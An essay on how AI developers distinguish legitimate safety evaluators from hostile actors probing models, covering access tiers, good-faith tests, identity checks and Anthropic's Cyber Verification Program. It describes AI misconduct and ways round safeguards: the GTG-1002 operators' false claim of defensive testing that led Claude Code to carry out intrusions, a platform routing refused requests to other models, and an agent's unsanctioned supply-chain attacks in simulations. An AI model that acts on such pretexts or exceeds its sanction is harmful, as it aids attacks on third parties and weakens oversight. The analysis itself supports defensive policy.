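# Telling safety evaluators of AI systems apart from hostile actors

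## What outside evaluators do and why it can look like an attack

Companies that develop advanced AI systems let outside people and organizations test them, sometimes before release and more often after. These outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, flaws or weak safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, such as training a model to refuse some requests, banning an account, or running a classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks requests or answers it rates as harmful. Some evaluators work under contract with the developer, some work for governments, and others are academics or independent researchers who test a product that anyone can use.

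Much of this work consists of asking a system for things it should not provide. Evaluators have to ask a model for help making a dangerous virus to find out whether it could give that help, and they have to try to bypass a classifier to find out whether it can be bypassed. People who want to make the virus, or to sell a method of bypassing the classifier, may type the same things. Developers therefore have to tell the two groups apart, and it is not obvious what evidence would let them do so.

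### What evaluators test

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British security think tank RUSI, describes four kinds of assessment. Dangerous capability assessments test whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance through biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model would help a malicious person with a real harmful task. Safeguard tests check whether protective measures hold when somebody tries hard to get round them. Propensity assessments look for unwanted behaviour in the model, such as deception or sabotage. In the first three, the evaluator has to act much as a wrongdoer would.

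OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the company gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. The specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised, from beginning to end, and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Someone who read the transcript without knowing about the arrangement could well mistake it for attack planning.

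Tests of safeguards look even more like attacks, because testers have to try to break the safeguards, sometimes for hours. According to Computer Weekly's account of a December 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

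The suspicious conduct may come from the model when evaluators test agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps using software tools). In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An evaluator running this kind of test can request nothing harmful and still have a record that contains an attack.

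### What each kind of access would give a hostile actor

The minimum access an evaluator can have is the public product, which is often not enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a released product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits may rule out statistically sound results. A hostile actor has the same access as any other customer, which still offers a chance to learn which requests the system refuses. Hurel and colleagues warn that malicious actors can use even low-risk access to scout a system before a more serious attempt.

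A programming interface, or API, lets evaluators send a model thousands of requests, which they need because its answers vary and a single answer proves little. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show how likely each candidate for the next piece of text was and allow firmer estimates from fewer samples. Some let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose, which can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss. A hostile actor can use the same volume of requests for distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers without permission. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, and that records of fine-tuning experiments could aid misuse if they leaked.

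Evaluators also have good reason to want the model with its safeguards switched off, either as a helpful-only version or with the classifiers disabled. If the model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI says that the organisations testing its models in cybersecurity and biosafety worked both with and without the safety measures. Unlike the other kinds of access, this one leaves a hostile actor with no safeguards to get past. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

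With the deepest access, an evaluator can examine the model's internals, which are its activations (the values it computes while it works) and its weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model). This can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning the model would not. A thief who obtained the weights would have the model itself, and the developer could not take it back. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class the episode as accidental exposure. Developers can reduce the risk of theft or leaks by keeping the internals on their own servers, for example in secure enclaves, and letting evaluators work on them there.

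Access is usually classified by depth. Black-box access covers only requests and answers, grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. These categories are a poor guide to what a hostile actor would gain. Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only models, which will answer anything, as black-box because the evaluator still sees only answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) puts the same models in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with training data and source code. An agreement that grants "black-box access" could therefore mean access to the ordinary product or to a helpful-only model.

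Hurel and colleagues come closer to answering the question with a matrix of access types and risks, which they developed with experts over three workshops. The matrix has no row for models without safeguards, but three of its rows are relevant to the kinds of access described above.

| Access | Copying the model | Getting past safeguards | Altering the model | Using it for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
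| Sending requests and reading answers | medium | high | does not apply | medium |
| Reading internals | high | medium | does not apply | medium |
| Changing internals | medium | high | high | high |

Plain requests are rated high because "high" on this scale means that the access is a primary mechanism of the threat, and people mostly defeat safeguards by sending requests. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, do not measure how much damage would follow. They do suggest that a developer who guards only the weights will still have to tell evaluators from attackers.

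### Hostile reconnaissance, and its counterpart in AI

People who guard buildings face a similar problem, which they call hostile reconnaissance. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises organisations on physical and personnel security, and its *Hostile Reconnaissance* page uses the term for the phase in which people with malicious intent gather information. *Hostile Reconnaissance* (2016), guidance from NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, gives a fuller definition: "Purposeful observation with the intention of collecting information" for use in planning a hostile act against a specific target. According to CPNI, such people want to know the state of a site's security, its weak points, and how likely they are to be caught or to succeed.

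Observing a site may involve only standing in a street with a camera, and only the intention makes it hostile. NPSA has had to deal with this directly because members of the public now film sensitive premises to post the footage online. NPSA's *Social Media Auditors* (2023) tells security staff that these people want attention and film openly, whereas hostile reconnaissance is almost always covert. Filming openly is a useful but imperfect sign that someone is harmless. An NPSA poster for staff warns that auditing "could be cover for more hostile intent", and the 2023 guidance adds that hostile people may watch what a harmless auditor has posted.

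The AI counterpart is hostile probing, which means testing an AI system to learn how to misuse it, copy it or defeat its safeguards. CPNI's list applies fairly well here, since the prober wants to know which requests the classifier misses, whether anyone is watching, and how soon the developer closes an account.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, someone who photographs a fence normally means to attack whatever is behind it, while someone who probes a model may intend to harm a person with no connection to the developer, so the "specific target" may not be visible at all. Second, photographing a fence is only preparation, but a model's answer can already be what the hostile actor wanted, so reconnaissance and theft may happen in the same exchange.

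### Activities that resemble evaluation

Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as an adversary would. In computer security the term implies permission, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI community also uses it for outside testing done with or without the developer's consent. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) distinguishes authorised teams that imitate attackers from researchers without prior authorisation, who it says should report their findings through the developer's disclosure channels. Much evaluation is not red teaming. For example, OpenAI's panel of specialists measured what a model could do for a novice, and there was no safeguard to break.

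Permission also matters to good faith, though the two are distinct. Longpre and colleagues extend the US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research to AI. Under this definition, good faith means testing to find and fix flaws, in a way meant to avoid harm. A tester can meet that standard without permission or fall short of it despite having approval.

A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with the client's agreement, to find its weaknesses. A tester who does this with an AI model is using the model as a tool to examine the network. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* therefore separates evaluators, who seek assurance about the model itself, from defenders who use models in their security work. The tester needs the network owner's permission, and the AI developer usually can't see whether it was given.

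Most specialists who send alarming requests are neither testing the system nor attacking it. A virologist doing dual-use work, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, might ask how a virus spreads just because she wants the answer. Her requests may match an evaluator's word for word, but she isn't trying to learn whether the safeguard works and has no findings to report.

Distillation resembles evaluation more in its traffic than in its content. Both can involve an automated stream of systematic requests across many subjects, and the individual requests may be innocent. The person distilling wants the answers to train another model. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have built models this way. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI complained of abuse of its interface and did not allege illegal access.

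### The same 500 prompts

Suppose a developer has put a classifier in front of its model to block requests for help with dangerous biology. Two people separately open accounts and send the same 500 prompts to see what gets through. The classifier stops 480 and misses 20, so both people now have the same list of 20 gaps. One sells the list, and the other sends it to the developer, which repairs the classifier.

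The evaluator and the seller differ only in ways that the prompts don't show, so any rule that takes only the prompts as input must treat them alike. It can let both continue, which wrongly admits the seller, or block both, which wrongly excludes the evaluator. Making the choice at random doesn't help, because a rule that admits such a sender with probability *p* wrongly admits the seller with probability *p* and wrongly excludes the evaluator with probability 1 − *p*, and these always add up to one. A better classifier would reduce the number of gaps, which is well worth doing, but it would not make the rule better at telling these two people apart.

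The clearest difference between them, that one reports the gaps and the other sells them, also appears only after the 500 answers have gone out. Real cases will be less clear-cut. Somebody could report ten of the gaps and sell the other ten, or publish all 20 because they sincerely believe publicity will get them fixed.

### Two errors and who pays for them

False admission means letting a hostile actor in as an evaluator. False exclusion means shutting a real evaluator out.

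When a developer mistakenly admits a hostile actor, it bears much of the loss if its model is stolen or copied, but most of the harm from a weapon or cyberattack falls on people who never dealt with the developer. The size of the loss depends heavily on the access given. A seller admitted to the public product finds 20 gaps that the developer can close once it learns of them, but the developer cannot fix a copy of the weights that someone has taken.

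False exclusion harms the evaluator, who may lose an account needed for other work. It also harms everyone who relies on the system, because the flaw remains. Charnock and colleagues stress this second harm. When evaluators have too little access, they miss a model's dangerous abilities, and the developer releases it because the results were reassuring. Exclusion can be partial. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most.

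Fear of exclusion also harms research. Longpre and colleagues report, from informal discussions with people in the field, that some researchers wait to see what happens to others before they begin, or choose milder problems over the most important ones.

The developer usually makes the decision but suffers only part of the harm from either error. It may even gain from some false exclusions. Harrington and Vermeulen observe that developers, as gatekeepers, can favour research that threatens them less commercially. False exclusions are also harder to notice, because nobody hears of the flaw that a rejected researcher would have found, whereas admitting a hostile actor may cause a public scandal.

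Whether a developer should admit an applicant depends on the relative harm of a false admission and a false exclusion, as well as on the probability that the applicant is hostile. Let *q* be that probability, *A* the harm from a false admission and *E* the harm from a false exclusion. Admitting the applicant has an expected harm of *qA*, and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*E*, so admission is the less harmful choice only when *q* is below *E*/(*A* + *E*). If a false admission would be 99 times as harmful as a false exclusion, the developer should refuse anyone whose chance of being hostile exceeds one in a hundred. If the harms were equal, the threshold would be one in two. Two developers with the same evidence about an applicant could therefore reasonably decide differently if one is offering a chat window and the other a model without safeguards.

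To estimate *q*, the developer needs evidence from outside the prompts, which could come from three tests. A test of purpose covers why the person is probing and what they mean to do with the results. A test of credentials covers who they are, where they work and who will answer for them. A test of conduct covers whether they announced the work beforehand, how they use the account over time, and where they send the list of 20 gaps.

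## Whether purpose can be established

Purpose seems the natural one of the three tests to start with, because it makes one of the two people with the same 500 prompts an evaluator and the other a seller. US prosecutors already apply a test of this kind to people who break into computers.

### The Justice Department's definition

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research as hacking. The definition they use is in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. The department took the wording from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights on when people may lawfully get round digital locks. It has three parts:

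- The aim of the access: the person accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The manner of testing: the person works "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- The use of the findings: the person uses them "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or services, or of the people who rely on them.

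The required aim must be the researcher's only aim, but the required use need only be the main one, so a researcher who reports a flaw and also gives a conference talk about it can still qualify. The aim requirement is partly circular, because it defines good-faith research as good-faith testing. Most of the practical content is in the requirements on manner and use.

A developer can observe aim, manner and use at different times, if at all. In the example of the 500 prompts, the developer never observes the tester's aim and can only be told about it. It can observe some of her manner during the testing, such as whether she stops after showing that the classifier misses a kind of request or carries on until she has a complete set of instructions. It can't see whether she stores the answers safely. The use comes last, and the developer learns of it only if she reports her findings rather than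 selling them. The lack of a report proves little, since she may still be writing it.

Even reporting a flaw is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The Justice Department gives extortion as its example of research that is not in good faith.

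Prosecutors can establish purpose more easily than an AI developer can, because they decide after the event and can obtain private messages and bank records. Under the manual, they should decline a case when the evidence shows both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. The manual also suggests ways to prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised, such as a clear written warning or the defendant's own statements. Such evidence shows knowledge but not purpose, because a researcher and a thief who ignore the same warning both know that their access is unauthorised.

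A developer has to judge a user's purpose before or while the account is in use, often with little more than an email address, a payment method and the text of the requests. When the Department of Justice announced its enforcement policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), it warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New DOJ CFAA enforcement policy offers solace*, adds that the policy may encourage hostile actors to pose as researchers.

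### The argument against stated purpose

The case against relying on what people say about their purpose is short:

1. An evaluator and an attacker differ in the use they will make of what they find.
2. The developer sees only their statements about that use and whatever traces it leaves.
3. A false statement costs nothing.

Therefore stated purpose does not separate them.

Suppose one applicant in ten is hostile, and a developer admits anyone who writes "I am testing your safeguards". Before the developer adopted this rule, the sentence may have been a fair guide to who was an evaluator, because nobody had a reason to lie. Once the developer rewards it, hostile applicants will soon write it as often as evaluators do. One in ten of the people who write it will then be hostile, the same share as among all applicants, so the sentence will no longer help the developer tell the two groups apart.

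The claim that evaluators and attackers differ only in how they use the findings is true of the people with the 500 prompts, because the example makes everything else equal. Real attackers often differ from evaluators in other ways too. Somebody who wants to break into a company must at some point direct the model at that company, whereas an evaluator can use a simulated target. The claim also assumes that each person has a single use in mind and knows what it is, but the ShinyHunters affiliate apparently had two, and some people do not know what their work is for.

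A developer can see much more than the argument suggests, because people bring whole projects to a model. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who wanted to buy German-made magnetometers through a Chinese distributor and claimed that the customer needed them for civilian biomedical work. The manager used the same account to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Anthropic could therefore compare the stated use of the goods with the use it inferred. However, it could not confirm any link between the final customer and the Russian government or defence industry for some of the orders.

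That evidence existed because the manager was candid with the model. People who expect the developer to read their conversations will be less candid, and Anthropic says that open malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated actor. A developer can therefore expect its best evidence of bad purposes to come from the less careful hostile actors.

Software can infer purpose from text to some extent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test for language models, uses sets of prompts that keep the task, subject and level of detail the same and vary only the expressed intent, from benign to ambiguous to malicious. A model does well if it helps fully when the intent is benign and gives limited help otherwise. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers become more accurate when their training takes intent into account. In both papers, "intent" means what a reader would infer from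 the prompt. Judging intent this way helps with people who reveal what they want, and it should prevent some refusals of innocent users. But a hostile person who words a request benignly would get full help from a model that behaved perfectly on *OpenSafeIntent*, and the incentive to lie grows as models adjust their help more to the stated purpose.

### GTG-1002, a false claim to be testing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a large operation that relied on such a statement. It detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government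 agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators claimed that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced the model that it was taking part in defensive testing. In a shorter summary published under the same title, Anthropic says instead that the operators told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In either version, the claim took a few sentences to make, and Claude took it at face value. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone asked the operators for the name of a client or a letter of authorisation.

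What gave the operators away was their conduct. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary originally had "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

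A claim to be testing a company's network is easier to check than a claim to be testing a model, because the company knows whether it hired testers. Any of the roughly 30 organisations could have said whether it had, and a developer could ask for that confirmation before helping with an intrusion. Someone who claims to be testing the model's own safeguards has no client who could confirm it, unless the developer commissioned the work and so already knows.

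Security specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

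Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with partner organisations. He acknowledged that people had done the hardest part, building the framework that ran the agents. To support the attribution, he cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and the fact that the operators kept office hours and did not work at weekends. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, while MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice. If she is right, the episode is a poor guide to how long a false claim would go undetected if the people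 making it tried hard to stay hidden.

Most of these doubts are about who the attackers were and how much the AI did, but one also affects the attackers' claim to be doing defensive testing. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refuses to believe that attackers can get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He has a point, because if a bare claim of defensive testing were enough, real defenders ought to find the model just as compliant. Persistence may explain the difference, since a group that has built a whole framework around a model will try again after a refusal, while a tester with an afternoon to spare may give up. In that case the safeguard would wrongly exclude some defenders and wrongly admit some spies. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic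 has not published the conversations.

### Commitments that are costly to fake

GTG-1002 fits the argument well because the operators gave up nothing by making their statement. An applicant could instead tie a stated purpose to a commitment that would burden anyone with a different purpose. Possible commitments include registering a protocol before testing starts, naming a sponsor and setting a fixed date for disclosing the findings.

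A registered protocol sets out what the tester will ask, how many times, and when she will stop. The developer can compare the traffic with the protocol and see if, for example, a tester who registered 500 prompts about biology turns to banking software. But a hostile actor could register the same 500 prompts and keep to them exactly. The protocol would limit what he could obtain, but the developer would still not know what he wanted it for.

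Backing from a sponsor such as a university or a foundation is a credential whose value depends on how well the sponsor has checked the tester and whether it would suffer if she turned out to be a criminal. Most criminals would struggle to find a sponsor, but an intelligence service could create one or use an existing one, and an honest independent researcher may have none.

A disclosure deadline comes closest to distinguishing a safety evaluator from a hostile actor, because it concerns how the findings are used. If a tester must give the developer her list of gaps within 30 days, a buyer knows that the list will soon be worthless and will pay less for it. She might try to withhold ten of the 20 gaps, but if she declared the test beforehand and the developer keeps its logs, the developer can rerun all 500 prompts and find the missing ten. The deadline works against a hostile actor who wants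 the list of gaps, but one who wants the answers themselves, such as instructions for making a toxin, has them on the first day and loses nothing by meeting it.

As an invented example of how far such commitments could go, suppose that 1,000 people apply, 100 of them hostile, and the developer demands all three commitments. If 80 per cent of the evaluators and 10 per cent of the hostile applicants accept, the developer admits 720 evaluators and 10 hostile actors, and turns away 180 evaluators. The probability that an admitted applicant is hostile falls from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If a false admission does 20 times as much harm as a false exclusion, the developer should admit people whose chance of being hostile is below about 4.8 per cent, which includes this group. If a false admission is 99 times as harmful, the limit is 1 per cent and the developer should not admit them.

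The 10 hostile actors who remain are unlikely to be typical of the original 100. A commitment deters people who would lose more by making it than they would gain from access, so those who still accept it will tend to be the ones who value access most or can fake the commitment most easily. States and well-funded groups fit both descriptions, and they may also be able to do the most harm. If so, a developer that treated the 1.4 per cent as an ordinary risk would underestimate *A*, the harm from a false admission.

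### Five biology cases

Anthropic's report of September 2026 includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists wanted help with their work and were not evaluating the model. Their cases are still a good test of whether a developer can establish purpose, because Anthropic had investigators, many of the conversations and, in some cases, draft grant applications and progress reports. Even with this evidence, Anthropic concluded, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The report describes them as working scientists and withholds their names, institutions and countries.

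| Research | What Anthropic learned about the user | What the ban rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, including how well it spreads | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute; they used a platform serving dozens of life scientists | The platform's evasion of regional limits and safeguards |
| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | A credible institutional setting; a US server and a privacy-focused email service hid the user's location and identity | Covert access from an unsupported region |
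| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | One of more than a dozen customers of a reseller | The reseller's covert access and its links to a banned group of accounts |
| Atlas of venom peptides, with software to optimise them | An explicit aim of finding new medicines, though some targets were paralytic; state support | Evasion of regional limits |
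| Redesign of toxins by computer | A largely therapeutic framing, within a national research programme | Breach of the policy on supported regions |

In both the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic says it banned the user because of their region. It says in general terms that the users in the other three cases got around regional controls and tried to obscure the purpose of their research. The content of the work and the military institute prompted the chikungunya investigation, but Anthropic did not claim to have found out what the research was for. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz's article for the New York Times, quotes Klein as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

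A regional rule is much easier to apply than a test of purpose, but it is a poor substitute for one. Anyone who uses Claude in an unsupported region has to evade the limits, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon, so evasion does not help distinguish between those users. A scientist in a supported region who intends serious harm has no regional limit to evade. Anthropic's figures illustrate the first problem. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A CNN report carried by Scripps News described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, which is much more alarming than what Anthropic wrote.

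Some of the conduct went beyond evading regional limits. The developer of the chikungunya platform arranged for other companies' models to handle requests that Claude would refuse, and told Claude this was a remedy for excessive refusals. The original proposal was for gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, but later documents from the same research described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in quarterly progress reports. Someone working on a weapon might do all of this, but so might a scientist who was tired of refusals or protecting unpublished results. How much concealment reveals about purpose depends on how often each kind of person does it.

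According to Volz, Anthropic chose caution because it could not rule out a malicious purpose and a mistake might have done grave harm. That choice is defensible, because if wrongly admitting someone could contribute to an epidemic, the developer should refuse even people who are probably innocent, and it can openly say that they probably are. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, went further and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published evidence does not support that description. Weber's argument that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited weapons is a reason to assume a higher initial probability of malicious purpose for applicants from certain institutions. But it does not show what these particular scientists were doing, and Anthropic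 has not said which countries they worked in.

### People who do not know the purpose they serve

Anthropic mentions a historical case in which honest answers about purpose would have been as misleading as lies. Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that created and produced biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became the programme's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992. He described scientists who learned what the work was for only after promotion into an inner circle.

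If a Biopreparat scientist had asked a model for help and said the work was defensive, the statement would have been sincere, and a perfect lie detector would have passed it. But the relevant purpose was that of the people who directed the programme, and they would not have been the ones typing. The argument against relying on stated purpose therefore doesn't depend on false statements being easy to make.

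A client might likewise hire a security contractor to probe a model, call it a safety audit, and keep the results for an attack. The contractor, believing this, would register an honest protocol and follow it, so questions about the contractor's own motives would achieve very little. A commitment to disclose the findings to the developer would still be useful, because the developer would receive them whatever the contractor believed. Naming the sponsor would help if the developer investigated the sponsor as well as the contractor.

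Biopreparat shows that such deception is possible on a large scale, but not how common it is. Anthropic offers it as an analogy and presents no evidence that anyone deceived the scientists in its five cases. The chikungunya application looks similar because it involves civilian researchers and a military institute, but many countries have military institutes that do real medical research.

### Anthropic's conclusion about classifiers

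Anthropic argues from the venom and toxin cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that a classifier therefore "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It says "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through what it calls trusted user programmes. These are verification programmes, in which a developer relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked.

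The claim about classifiers is right, but the cases are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Anthropic says that its classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it was built to stop novices from obtaining information about known biological weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. Letting through requests outside its scope doesn't show that the classifier is unable to identify intent. The argument from identical prompts is better support, and it holds for any classifier that sees only the text. Classifiers were useful in two of the other cases, where they blocked the chikungunya application and confined the avian influenza researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, but they did this by restricting a subject, which doesn't require knowing the user's intent.

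The failure of classifiers does not by itself show that trusted user programmes are the only safe route. A developer could also withhold the most dangerous capabilities from everybody, or let approved people use them only in a secure setting where they cannot take the answers away. Anthropic does not show that these alternatives are unsafe, though they may well be less useful. The proposal at the end of its discussion is easier to defend than the claim that no other route is safe. It supplements a list of trusted users with signals about the account and the institution, enough data retention to detect misuse, and filters on the riskiest content.

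Anthropic runs such programmes itself, so its conclusion favours an arrangement where it decides who may use its most capable systems. It also chose the five cases and withheld the details others would need to check them. It had a good reason to withhold those details, since naming the scientists could have put them in danger, but readers still have to take its description of each case on trust. Weber, who does not work for Anthropic, also wants to limit these capabilities to trusted researchers.

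A trusted user programme does not establish an applicant's purpose, whoever runs it. It could have refused all five scientists because of where they worked, and it might have refused the two planning work on chikungunya and avian influenza because of their subject, without learning what any of them intended. For applicants in supported countries, it would have to rely on their posts, institutions and answers to its questions. A Biopreparat scientist could have cited a real post at a real institute and answered every question truthfully.

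## Credentials checked by AI developers

An AI developer that can't establish an applicant's purpose can still check evidence of who she is, what she is competent to do, and whether a particular piece of work is authorised. For example, a penetration tester who wants a developer to relax the safeguards that keep interrupting her work might show a passport, a certificate from a practical hacking exam, and a letter in which a bank agrees to let her attack its network next week.

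An applicant can have any one of these credentials without the others. Most criminals could produce a genuine passport. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who had earned bug bounties might well have passed the exam. A bank could sign a letter for an amateur who then accidentally takes down its payment system.

The proofs also last for different lengths of time. A passport stays valid for years, and a certificate may too, but the bank's letter covers one network for one week. A developer can learn a fair amount about applicants' identity and competence by checking once, when they join, but it has to check authorisation again for every job.

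These credentials don't prove what someone intends to do. But lying about it is riskier for people who give their real names, because the developer can ban them, sue them or report them to the police.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. From April 2026 the company made exceptions through two schemes. Project Glasswing provided Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for this work, to organisations that secure critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other models for vetted professionals. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table gives the rules from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December.

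| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits (code that uses a vulnerability) | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
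| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms. At the launch, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) said individual researchers "with a record of reporting vulnerabilities" might qualify, but the December rules do not list such a record as a requirement. Anthropic checks identity at this tier and largely relies on the applicant's own statements for everything else.

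Applicants for Red Team Access must provide much more evidence, which varies by type of applicant. A company's own red team has to document the company's security programme, for example with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its lead, give a rough headcount, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must give some evidence of the testers' skill, which can be certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A government red team must provide all of this except the evidence about the security programme.

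An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and have two certified testers. It must also produce a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

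For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government. The rules do not specify which agencies are involved or what they look for. A government may know that a respectable-looking company is a front, which no business registry would record. A foreign grid operator must therefore satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

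### What the requirements prove

| Requirement | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie, or company registration | Who the applicant is | Who types the later requests |
| Testers' certificates, CVE credits, conference talks | Competence | Whether they use it lawfully |
| Redacted contract or client reference | Competence, and that a past client authorised a past job | Whether the next job is authorised |
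| Confirmation that someone approves each test in advance | Authorisation | Whether the confirmation is true |
| Secure login, short-lived keys, company devices | None of the three; they keep others out of the account | What the approved user does |

Authorisation is the weakest of the three here. A company's own red team only has to confirm that it will get permission for each test, and an established testing firm can qualify without submitting anything about its clients' permission, although the programme's rules forbid testing without authorisation. Requiring a letter for every job would be slow, and Anthropic would have to phone many organisations to verify them. But GTG-1002's operators claimed to be doing authorised defensive testing, and a letter and a phone call could have checked that kind of claim.

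Anthropic verifies the identity of only the organisation and the person who submits the application. An approved red team may add only people who belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks. The organisation therefore vets most of the 75 people who may use the account.

Anthropic continues to oversee members of the programme after admitting them. It requires them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated safety flags. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. It can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so members have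 to trust its reading of those policies.

Some activities stay banned at every tier, including the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also bans "any request with stated malicious intent".

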